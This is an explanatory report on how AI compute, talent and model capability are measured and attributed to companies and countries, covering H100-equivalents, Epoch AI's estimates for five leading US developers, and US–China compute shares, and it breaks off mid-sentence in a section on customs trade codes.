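# Comparing AI progress across companies and countries: compute, talent and capability

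## What is compared, and how chips, researchers and models are assigned to an actor

Figures on AI progress usually describe the whole field. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, found in data up to December 2025 that the best score on its capability index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That trend follows whichever model is best at the time, so it doesn't show how any particular company or country is progressing. Comparing companies or countries requires a separate data series for each, measured in the same way, to show who has more compute or talent, who is ahead and who is improving faster.

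Some of these series cover inputs: computing power (compute), researchers and money. Others cover results, meaning what the finished models can do. Money buys chips and pays salaries, researchers use the chips to try out ideas and train models, and the trained models perform well or badly on tests and at work. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability known at the time. It still discusses the lead in compute separately from the lead in "model intelligence". This separation is useful because a company can have money but find no chips for sale, or own many chips and train a mediocre model on them.

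Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, says observers can mistake an input for a result, as when some commentators infer that China will win in AI because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's power, and more power does not supply the advanced chips and memory that Chinese developers lack.

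### Why forecasters and governments want separate figures

Allan Dafoe called early for this kind of measurement in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He asks what the key inputs to AI research are, and whether researchers can measure how they are currently distributed and how fast they are changing. He lists compute, talent, data, insight and money as plausible inputs, and asks whether each has a sensible measure or at least a useful proxy. He writes that the exercise should be "disaggregated at the level of the strategically relevant actor", which in practice means finding out which organisations and countries matter most, and how their inputs, capabilities and performance differ and change. He singles out China as potentially pivotal and relatively poorly understood.

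The agenda also proposes models of an "AI production function", which would predict progress from compute, talent, data, investment and time. Here too Dafoe asks about actors, specifically how quickly they can buy these assets and how easily a newcomer can enter or leapfrog. He had few numbers to work with. The compute trends he cites are field-wide, including Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez's finding that the compute behind leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over five years. He wanted more numbers partly for safety reasons. He thought the danger from AI systems that do not share human values was probably much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety work takes time and resources that a racing developer may not spare.

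In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that developers improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he argues, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead authoritarian states, chiefly China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

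*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. If that is right, democracies acting alone could not gain Amodei's year or two without first widening the lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei thinks they could widen it over three to five years by restricting chip sales, stopping smuggling and protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. Kumari also reports that President Trump starts from the same lead but concludes that the United States must not risk it by slowing down at all.

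Amodei's limit also rests on the assumption that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed. ChinaTalk disputes this and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow closely on American work, for instance by training on the outputs of US models or reusing methods that US laboratories had already proven. If so, an American slowdown would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and the US would keep part of its lead. A single trend for the whole field cannot settle this disagreement, because it does not show how one actor's progress depends on another's.

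In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is a multi-year lead in compute, about nine to one, rather than its lead of a few months in research. He concludes that the United States can slow down, because it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. The nine-to-one ratio compares countries; between one leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart, Parrack puts the ratio at about 3.5. He thinks this may make research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because research speeds up less than proportionally when more of it runs in parallel. The two compute ratios are compatible because a national total includes every company's chips, and no single laboratory can use them all. Parrack also considers the objection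 that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot, in which case the 3.5 would be the wrong figure to rely on.

### Units: FLOP, stocks, flows and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Total FLOP measures the amount of calculation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is 3.4 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as much. Epoch also rates its confidence in each estimate. It labels the DeepSeek-V3 figure "confident", the GPT-4 figure "likely", and its figure of 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 "speculative". It gives no figure for most recent Gemini and Claude models. Comparisons of training compute are therefore least reliable for some of the most important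 developers.

A stock is what an actor has at a given date, and a flow is what it adds or spends over a period. The chips a company owns at the end of the year are a stock, while the chips it buys during a quarter and the compute it spends on a training run are flows. A stock can grow while the flow into it shrinks. Suppose a company starts the year with a million chips and buys 200,000 more, after buying 400,000 the year before. Its stock grows by a fifth even though its purchases have halved.

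The amount of calculation a stock of chips performs also depends on how long the chips run and on their utilisation (the share of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice). For example, 10,000 hypothetical chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and take about 61 days to reach the GPT-4 total. At 20 per cent utilisation, they would take about 122 days.

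Companies own many kinds of chip, so researchers need a common unit for the stock. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes as its yardstick the H100, an AI chip from the US company Nvidia:

H100e = number of chips × (rated FLOP/s of the chip ÷ rated FLOP/s of an H100)

For a mixed fleet, the researcher applies the formula to each type of chip and adds the results. Epoch AI rates each chip by its peak number of operations per second in 8-bit, a low-precision number format, or in 16-bit if the chip does not support 8-bit. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. A company with 10,000 H100s, 20,000 TPUv7s and 30,000 older chips, each rated at half an H100, would have 10,000 + 46,000 + 15,000 = 71,000 H100e from 60,000 physical chips.

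The formula uses only rated arithmetic speed, so it leaves out memory bandwidth, software and utilisation, all of which affect real output. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. When a large model generates text, the arithmetic units are often idle while they wait for data, so two chips with the same H100e value can serve customers at quite different speeds. Engineers have to adapt their programs to each family of chips, and they may reach much less of the rating on a chip with immature software. Utilisation also depends on how reliably thousands of chips work together and how busy the operator keeps them. An H100e total is best read as an upper bound on arithmetic, and comparisons are more reliable between fleets of similar chips than between, say, Nvidia's chips and Huawei's.

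Some comparisons use electrical power instead. Epoch AI bases its power figures on each chip's rated maximum sustained draw, and notes that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips. Comparing one company's chip power with another's facility power therefore skews the result by a factor of about two.

Chip counts also depend on when a chip is first included. Epoch bases most of its estimates on the revenue that chip vendors report, and vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The chips must then reach their final owner, and installation takes further weeks or months. During fast growth, the number of chips delivered can be well above the number in operation. The gap may vary between actors, depending on how fast each one builds data centres.

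### Four rules for assigning a chip

After counting the chips, a researcher needs a rule for attributing each one to an actor. Four common rules attribute a chip to the place where it is located, the firm that owns it, the organisation that uses it, or the country where the company that ultimately controls the owner is headquartered.

A Singaporean firm could buy a chip from an American maker, install it in a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to an AI developer in China.

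| Rule | Country that gets the chip | What the rule helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Which government can inspect the chip or cut its power |
| Ownership | Singapore | Whose companies decide who may rent it |
| Use | China | Whose models it helps to train and run |
| Headquarters | Singapore, or the parent company's country if the owner has a foreign parent | Which government has legal authority over the controlling company |

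The last two columns show why no rule is right for every purpose. A forecast of Chinese models should count the chip as China's, while a study of where data centres are located should count it as Malaysia's. The headquarters rule gives the same answer as the ownership rule as long as the Singaporean firm is independent. If the firm were a subsidiary of an American cloud company, the headquarters rule would assign the chip to the United States, even though its location hadn't changed. None of the four rules depends on the chip maker's nationality.

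Epoch AI assigns chips by ownership, and its category "China" means companies based in mainland China, not the Chinese state. It credits rented compute to the company that rents it out, so its Chinese total excludes what Chinese firms rent from clouds abroad, including the chip in the example. It also doesn't track which countries the chips are in. It thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, but US companies commonly build data centres in other countries. It estimates the chips that reach China in breach of US export controls as a separate category, which readers have to switch on.

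Ownership can be hard to determine. Epoch says it applies no strict legal or financial test, and some of the compute it assigns to a technology company belongs partly to outside investors or to the data centre's developer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so a table of owners lists those chips under Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud firms. A parent company's total, by contrast, can overstate the compute available to its AI laboratory. Google's chips serve its cloud customers and its own products as well as Google DeepMind.

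Epoch reports a median estimate of each owner's chips, usually with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when Epoch has good grounds to think that one owns more, because both estimates depend on the same uncertain total. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch believes, both companies probably own more, and their order stays the same.

The press often reports figures without explaining what counts as belonging to a country or company. Kumari, for example, relays a White House figure that the United States "accounts for" 74 per cent of the world's compute. This could mean the chips located in the United States or the chips that American companies own anywhere in the world, which are different totals.

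### The same choice for researchers and models

A comparison can assign researchers to the country where they work, to their employer or to the country where their employer's parent company has its headquarters. Unlike chips, researchers can also be assigned by origin. A hypothetical researcher who grew up in China and works in London for Google DeepMind is British by location, American by headquarters and Chinese by origin. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, so counting by origin instead of workplace moves a large number of people from America's total to China's. Workplace is the better guide to who will train the best models next year, while origin is more useful for judging who might one day move.

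Models also need a country label, and Google DeepMind's are hard to assign. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with one of its American research teams in 2023. Epoch AI states that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 comes from the United States, but its accompanying table lists Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The label matters because Gemini 3 Pro was at the frontier for a time. It ranked first of 147 tracked models on its release in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3 Pro*. Epoch's statement holds if a joint label counts as American. The headquarters rule supports that reading because Google's parent company is in California, but a rule based on where the researchers work would not.

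Epoch AI has not used the same rule over time to assign models to countries. Its longer table lists DeepMind's Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022) under the United Kingdom alone, although Google already owned DeepMind. It lists PaLM, which Google's own research division built in 2022, under the United States alone. That table seems to use the laboratory's country rather than its parent company's. A later table lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, under the United States alone.

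Assigning Gemini 3 Pro to the United Kingdom alone would have cut the United States' lead over China from almost nine points to about five, based on the scores in the longer table. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, and the best Chinese model at the time, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.27. The best American model on Gemini 3 Pro's release date would then have been OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, at 150.33. The smaller lead would have lasted three weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 152.03.

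## How much computing power each leading AI company owns and uses

AI companies rarely publish how many chips they have, so outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips the makers have sold, then which companies own them, and then how much of that compute the leading developers use. The figures for Google and Meta depend on all three estimates. For OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX), Epoch starts mainly from the power or contents of the data centres they use.

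Few of the inputs are exact, so Epoch's researchers give each uncertain one, such as a chip's price, a range of plausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch publishes the median of these results and the 90 per cent interval around it. The interval's width depends on the ranges the researchers chose, and Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges "some guesswork" in choosing them.

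### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and reports its revenue from them every quarter, but it seldom says how many it has shipped. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, infer the number with a simple division:

number of chips = hardware revenue × share of that revenue from the chip type ÷ average price per chip

Only the revenue is directly observed. Each chip type's share of it comes mostly from executives' remarks to investors, and the price comes from press reports and analysts. In the quarter to January 2025, for instance, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper (the H100's generation). Epoch estimates that a typical Blackwell chip costs between $33,000 and $42,000, so $11 billion would buy roughly 260,000 to 330,000 of them. Prices are uncertain partly because large buyers get discounts.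 Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts raise the revenue per chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so the model's estimate amounts to roughly 7 per cent less compute than Huang's figures. The close match for Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks. After fixing an error in the code, the researchers found that the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions to bring the number down.

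Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 and said that about 65 per cent came from custom processors. Epoch infers from these figures and analysts' estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs. Nobody publishes TPU prices, so Epoch adds up the cost of the parts and applies an assumed profit margin for Broadcom. It estimates that a TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make and that Google pays about $12,000 for it.

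The assumed mix of chip generations matters even more than the price. In January 2026 the researchers revised their TPU model, mainly because experts told them that Google switches to new generations faster than they had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 per cent, but raised their estimated compute by 36 per cent.

No comparable revenue figure exists for Amazon's Trainium chips. You et al. estimated that two large campuses serving Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and assumed that this was about half of the total. They therefore put the total at 2 to 3 million at the end of 2025. Amazon has since disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, a figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses in its estimate for Anthropic. Some chips may have been awaiting installation, but the size of the gap suggests that the sales estimate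 was too high.

Adding up all the makers, Epoch arrives at about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025.

### From chips sold to owners

The largest owners of computing power are the hyperscalers, companies with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in this group. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not say how much each one buys, so Epoch AI divides the revenue using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3 per cent to Meta, 7.5 per cent to Amazon and 5.6 per cent to Google's parent company. The research firm Omdia also put Microsoft far ahead in 2024, with 485,000 Nvidia chips to Meta's 224,000.

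These splits are mostly for 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025. Epoch had no later analyst figures, so it adjusted the old shares to fit other evidence. If Meta had kept its 11 per cent share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, for example, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed wrong because Meta's spending was growing due to AI, so Epoch raised its share to about 13 per cent. Epoch also adds 3 to 6 per cent to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because they pay less per chip than other customers.

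A few owners disclose enough for a more direct count. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, reported both its number of chips and its power capacity for 2024. Epoch AI counted the chips in xAI's two large data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It studies such sites using satellite images, permits and company statements.

That leaves roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute without a named owner. Much of it probably belongs to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that concentrate on AI, like CoreWeave. Some belongs to projects backed by governments outside the United States, and some to companies that buy chips for their own use. Epoch has no full breakdown of this "Other" category. It calculates the category by subtracting the named owners' compute from the total, so errors in their figures also affect it.

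In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5 per cent. It had earlier put the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, and removing the excess would by itself raise that to about 70 per cent. The intervals around the estimates don't cover such mistakes, because they reflect only the uncertainties the researchers included in the model.

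Epoch AI now estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It leads because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of these. Meta and Microsoft also make their own chips, but Epoch AI excludes these because the volumes are much smaller.

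### Converting OpenAI's power into chips

OpenAI rents almost all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which was about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.74 million H100e, which works out to roughly 1,090 watts per H100e.

That number is an average across different types of chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its share of the server and networking equipment brings the total to about 1,453 watts. CoreWeave's disclosures support this figure. The company added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, and almost all the new chips were H100s or the similar H200s. A GB200, the common form of the first Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but has the rated performance of 2.53 H100s, so it uses only about 826 watts per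 H100e. A larger share of Blackwells would therefore have given OpenAI more compute from the same electricity.

OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips. Suppose, for simplicity, that its fleet contained only H100s and GB200s:

| Share of power going to GB200s | Watts per H100e | Compute from 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,453 | 1.31 million H100e |
| A quarter | 1,221 | 1.56 million H100e |
| Half | 1,053 | 1.80 million H100e |
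| All | 826 | 2.30 million H100e |

Shifting a tenth of the power from H100s to GB200s adds about 100,000 H100e. Epoch's estimate corresponds to a GB200 share of about 44 per cent in this simplified fleet. To estimate the real mix, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. Assuming a longer delay gives fewer Blackwells and a lower total.

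OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure is also ambiguous. Epoch gives a 90 per cent probability that it means IT power, the draw of the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole facility, including cooling, the power available to its computers would be lower by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7. A factor of 1.7 would reduce the estimated fleet to about a million H100e. OpenAI also rounded its figure, but an error of 50 megawatts would change the estimate by less than 3 per cent. Combining these uncertainties gives a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

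These figures don't measure how busy the chips were. The estimate also covers both research and inference (running finished models for customers). OpenAI split its compute spending about evenly between the two in 2025, so Epoch estimates its research and development compute at roughly 900,000 H100e.

### Spending as a second route

A company's compute can also be estimated from what it spends on renting it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Using typical rental prices, Epoch converts this into 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The interval is wider, from 1.14 to 2.41 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates differ more, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

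The main difficulty is estimating a fleet's size on 31 December from a bill for the whole year. When the fleet is growing several-fold a year, researchers have to assume how the growth was spread over the months. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024, for example, uses reported cloud compute spending of $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A growth curve through the two totals gives a spending rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the turn of the year. At Epoch's assumed price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, this would pay for about 209,000 H100e running continuously.

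Spending also allows comparisons with companies whose chips or power are unknown. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. If Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, the two together spent less than $680 million. OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much as Anthropic, so it would have spent at least 24 times as much as the pair. The ratios of compute could differ from these ratios of spending if Chinese developers pay more or less for each H100e. MiniMax and Zhipu are also much smaller than Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, so the comparison is weak evidence about China as a whole.

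### Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Anthropic has not published its power capacity, so Epoch relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, Epoch allows a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch also has to guess Anthropic's mix of Nvidia chips, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which provides less compute per watt than the others. The mix affects the compute estimate less for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20 to 80 per cent lowers Anthropic's estimate by only 15 per cent, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

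Data centres provide a partial check. Epoch estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably also serves Anthropic and held about 200,000. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total of more than a million is plausible.

Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but had about 75 per cent as much power at the end of the year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or that it pays less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI pays for Nvidia chips. The two companies' spending figures may also follow different accounting rules.

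SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its fleet is concentrated at the two Colossus sites and SpaceX, a listed company, has published details of both. Epoch counts 554,000 H100e there at the end of 2025 and adds about 60,000 for rented compute and smaller sites. The main uncertainty is whether part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was running by 31 December. In its documentation, Epoch gives that a one-in-three chance and arrives at a median of 635,000, slightly above the 615,000 in the post that announced the data.

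### Why Google and Meta are hardest to estimate

For Google and Meta, sales and ownership data give a reasonable total chip count for the parent company. Epoch then has to work out which chips were running and how many of those the AI laboratory used, because neither company publishes that breakdown.

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch thinks 3.4 million were in operation. Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI compute served Google Cloud, the division that rents computing to other businesses. But the cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's own model, which Epoch counts as DeepMind's compute. The other half also supports search, advertising and other products, and only part of it belongs to DeepMind. Epoch assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half:

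0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of Google's operating compute, or about 1.58 million H100e

Both percentages are largely judgement. Epoch considers anything from 20 to 60 per cent plausible for the cloud half and from 40 to 80 per cent for the internal half. Outside evidence does little to narrow these ranges. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that training for DeepMind took about 40 per cent of all Google's compute. Epoch notes that this is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because training and Gemini's consumer use together could leave no room in the internal half for Google's other work.

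At Meta, frontier AI work competes for chips with recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising and credits these systems with much of its recent growth, so it has good reason to give them many chips. Commentators estimated in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's AI chips. Later that year Meta spent heavily on hiring for its frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and promised it "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch estimates that the laboratory gets about half of Meta's computing power, with a range of 33 to 80 per cent, but calls the estimate "pretty rough". Meta had about 1.7 million H100e in operation, so the laboratory's share would be between about 570,000 and 1.4 million.

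Epoch is also unsure how much of DeepMind's research supports products such as advertising, and it has no firm definition of which uses count as "frontier AI".

### What the five estimates support

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosure |
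| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

The order of the top two is very uncertain. If the errors are independent, the medians and intervals imply only about a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind. The same rough calculation implies about a two-in-three chance that Anthropic had more than Meta's laboratory.

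OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain, although their intervals overlap too. Epoch AI says that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind". OpenAI had the larger compute bill and had raised about 50 per cent more money. The two estimates also share some of their uncertainty, because both convert power into a number of chips using the same figures for Nvidia's servers.

OpenAI's lead was probably larger than Epoch's totals show, because Epoch counts the two companies' compute differently. Cloud companies also run both developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute, and Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10 per cent. Microsoft paid for the equivalent compute for OpenAI's models, and Epoch leaves it out, though it could have been as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Excluding this compute for both companies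 would give about 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.07 million for Anthropic. Including it for both could give up to 2.2 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic.

SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Its interval overlaps Meta's but lies entirely below the other three. All five developers are American. Epoch believes they had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, but it also says it started with them because it knows the US industry best.

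### Owners and users

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e. The comparable world total counts only chips in operation, so it is lower than the 20 million H100e sold. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates this total at 16 million H100e if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six.

With a three-month delay, the five therefore used about 38 per cent of the total. A six-month delay would raise their share to about half, but it would also reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta, which include only installed chips. Epoch concludes that the five probably used less than half of the total, with OpenAI alone using 10 to 15 per cent.

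The rest ran recommender systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (which anyone may download and run) and AI for fields such as biology and video. This is how Meta could own more compute than OpenAI rented even though Meta's laboratory probably had less to use.

The gap between the compute SpaceX owns and the compute it uses grew quickly in 2026. At the end of 2025, its AI laboratory used nearly all the compute at the Colossus sites. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By mid-2026 the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e, of which Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 was large. Another contract gives Google the use of 110,000 chips, probably another 280,000 H100e, from October 2026. The ownership rule still counts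 all these chips as SpaceX's, but the use rule counts a large part of them as belonging to its competitors, including Google, which already owns more compute than any other company.

Google's contract also shows that estimates of computing power based on spending can be far off. Google will pay $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the chips are Blackwells. Long contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. A researcher who knew only the monthly payment and used the 2025 prices would estimate between 790,000 and 970,000 H100e, around three times the likely number.

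### Changes during 2026

The December 2025 figures are Epoch's latest for all five developers, and it has made no formal forecast for the end of 2026. The companies' ranking may already have changed. Colossus 1 and an expansion of the Indiana campus alone would have brought Anthropic to nearly 1.7 million H100e by mid-2026, about OpenAI's level in December 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony that its compute bill for 2026 would come to $50 billion, about three times the previous year's. Epoch cites outside forecasts that put both companies at 5 to 6 GW of power by the end of 2026.

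Anthropic is also starting to own chips. Broadcom says Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips, and Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's remarks as a target of 1 GW for 2026. That would be about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Anthropic's estimated use at the end of 2025.

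## How much AI computing power each country has

All five developers in Epoch's estimates are American, but some of their chips are in other countries and many other organisations use AI chips, so the estimates don't show how much of the world's compute is in the United States. Researchers have estimated national shares by counting known computing clusters by location, adding up the chips that each country's companies own, or tracing chips through customs and production records. All three methods put the United States at a little over 70 per cent. Their figures for China range from 5 to 15 per cent, so the United States could have anywhere from five to about fourteen times as much compute as China.

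### Counting known clusters

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They searched company announcements, data on well-known AI models and the Top500, a supercomputer ranking based on results that owners submit voluntarily. For each system they looked up the chips, owner, location and date it began operating. They included a system if it was on a single campus, used chips suitable for training large models and, when it began operating, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 similar chips to qualify.

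The United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. Britain, Germany and Japan, which have long been strong in conventional supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is best for large, well-known systems, and the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues say coverage varies between companies, sectors and types of hardware, but believe the overall distribution is "broadly representative".

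The national shares depend on that belief. If the researchers found Chinese systems half as often as systems elsewhere, China's true share would be about 26 per cent and the American share about 65 per cent. If they found Chinese systems twice as often, China's share would be about 8 per cent.

The shares could be wrong in either direction. Google says little about where it installs its TPUs, so the dataset includes few of them, which lowers the American share. Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their systems, which would lower China's share, although Pilz and colleagues think this has not affected their coverage.

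Limited data also makes the historical trend uncertain. China appeared to have about 40 per cent of the dataset's computing capacity in 2022, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether this was real or resulted from the small number of systems they could find. If it was real, China's share fell by more than half in about three years.

The US Federal Reserve (2026) also ranks the United States first and China second in AI computing capacity, with Europe lagging. Its staff used Epoch AI's cluster data, which continues the same dataset, so the ranking is not independent confirmation. The Federal Reserve calls the Chinese figures lower bounds because they include only verified systems. This applies to China's total compute, but China's share isn't necessarily understated, because the dataset also misses most American capacity. The bank left China out of its chart of planned clusters up to 2030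 for lack of information, so the chart can't show whether the American lead will grow.

### Adding up the chips that companies own

The second method takes the estimates of chip sales and ownership from the previous section and groups the owners by the country where they are based. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is about a million H100e, less than OpenAI was using at the time.

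The five American hyperscalers owned 71 per cent. SpaceX's two Colossus sites add almost 3 per cent, and American cloud companies such as CoreWeave add more, so American companies must have owned more than 74 per cent. Part of the remainder belongs to buyers Epoch can't identify, so the exact American share can't be calculated.

This method covers far more of the world's compute than the census does, because it starts with nearly all the chips manufacturers have sold. But where an owner is headquartered doesn't show where its chips are or who uses them.

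### Following chips through customs

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a third kind of estimate, the AI Chip Imports explorer, which it updated in November. The explorer estimates where chips end up by combining customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, since customs records alone would miss chips that a country makes and keeps. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

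Customs records are useful because manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Packaging joins the finished silicon to its memory and puts it in a form that fits on a circuit board. Taiwan's export records therefore capture most of the world's supply before the chips spread out to many countries.

Researchers first have to decide which trade codes to count. Customs authorities classify goods with codes whose first six digits are the same worldwide, and none of these codes is reserved for AI hardware. Code 8542.31, for example, covers all kinds of processors, including those in phones and cars. Code 8471.50 covers processing units for computers, and 8473.30 covers computer parts. Nvidia's products fall under the last two codes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to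 Malaysia*.

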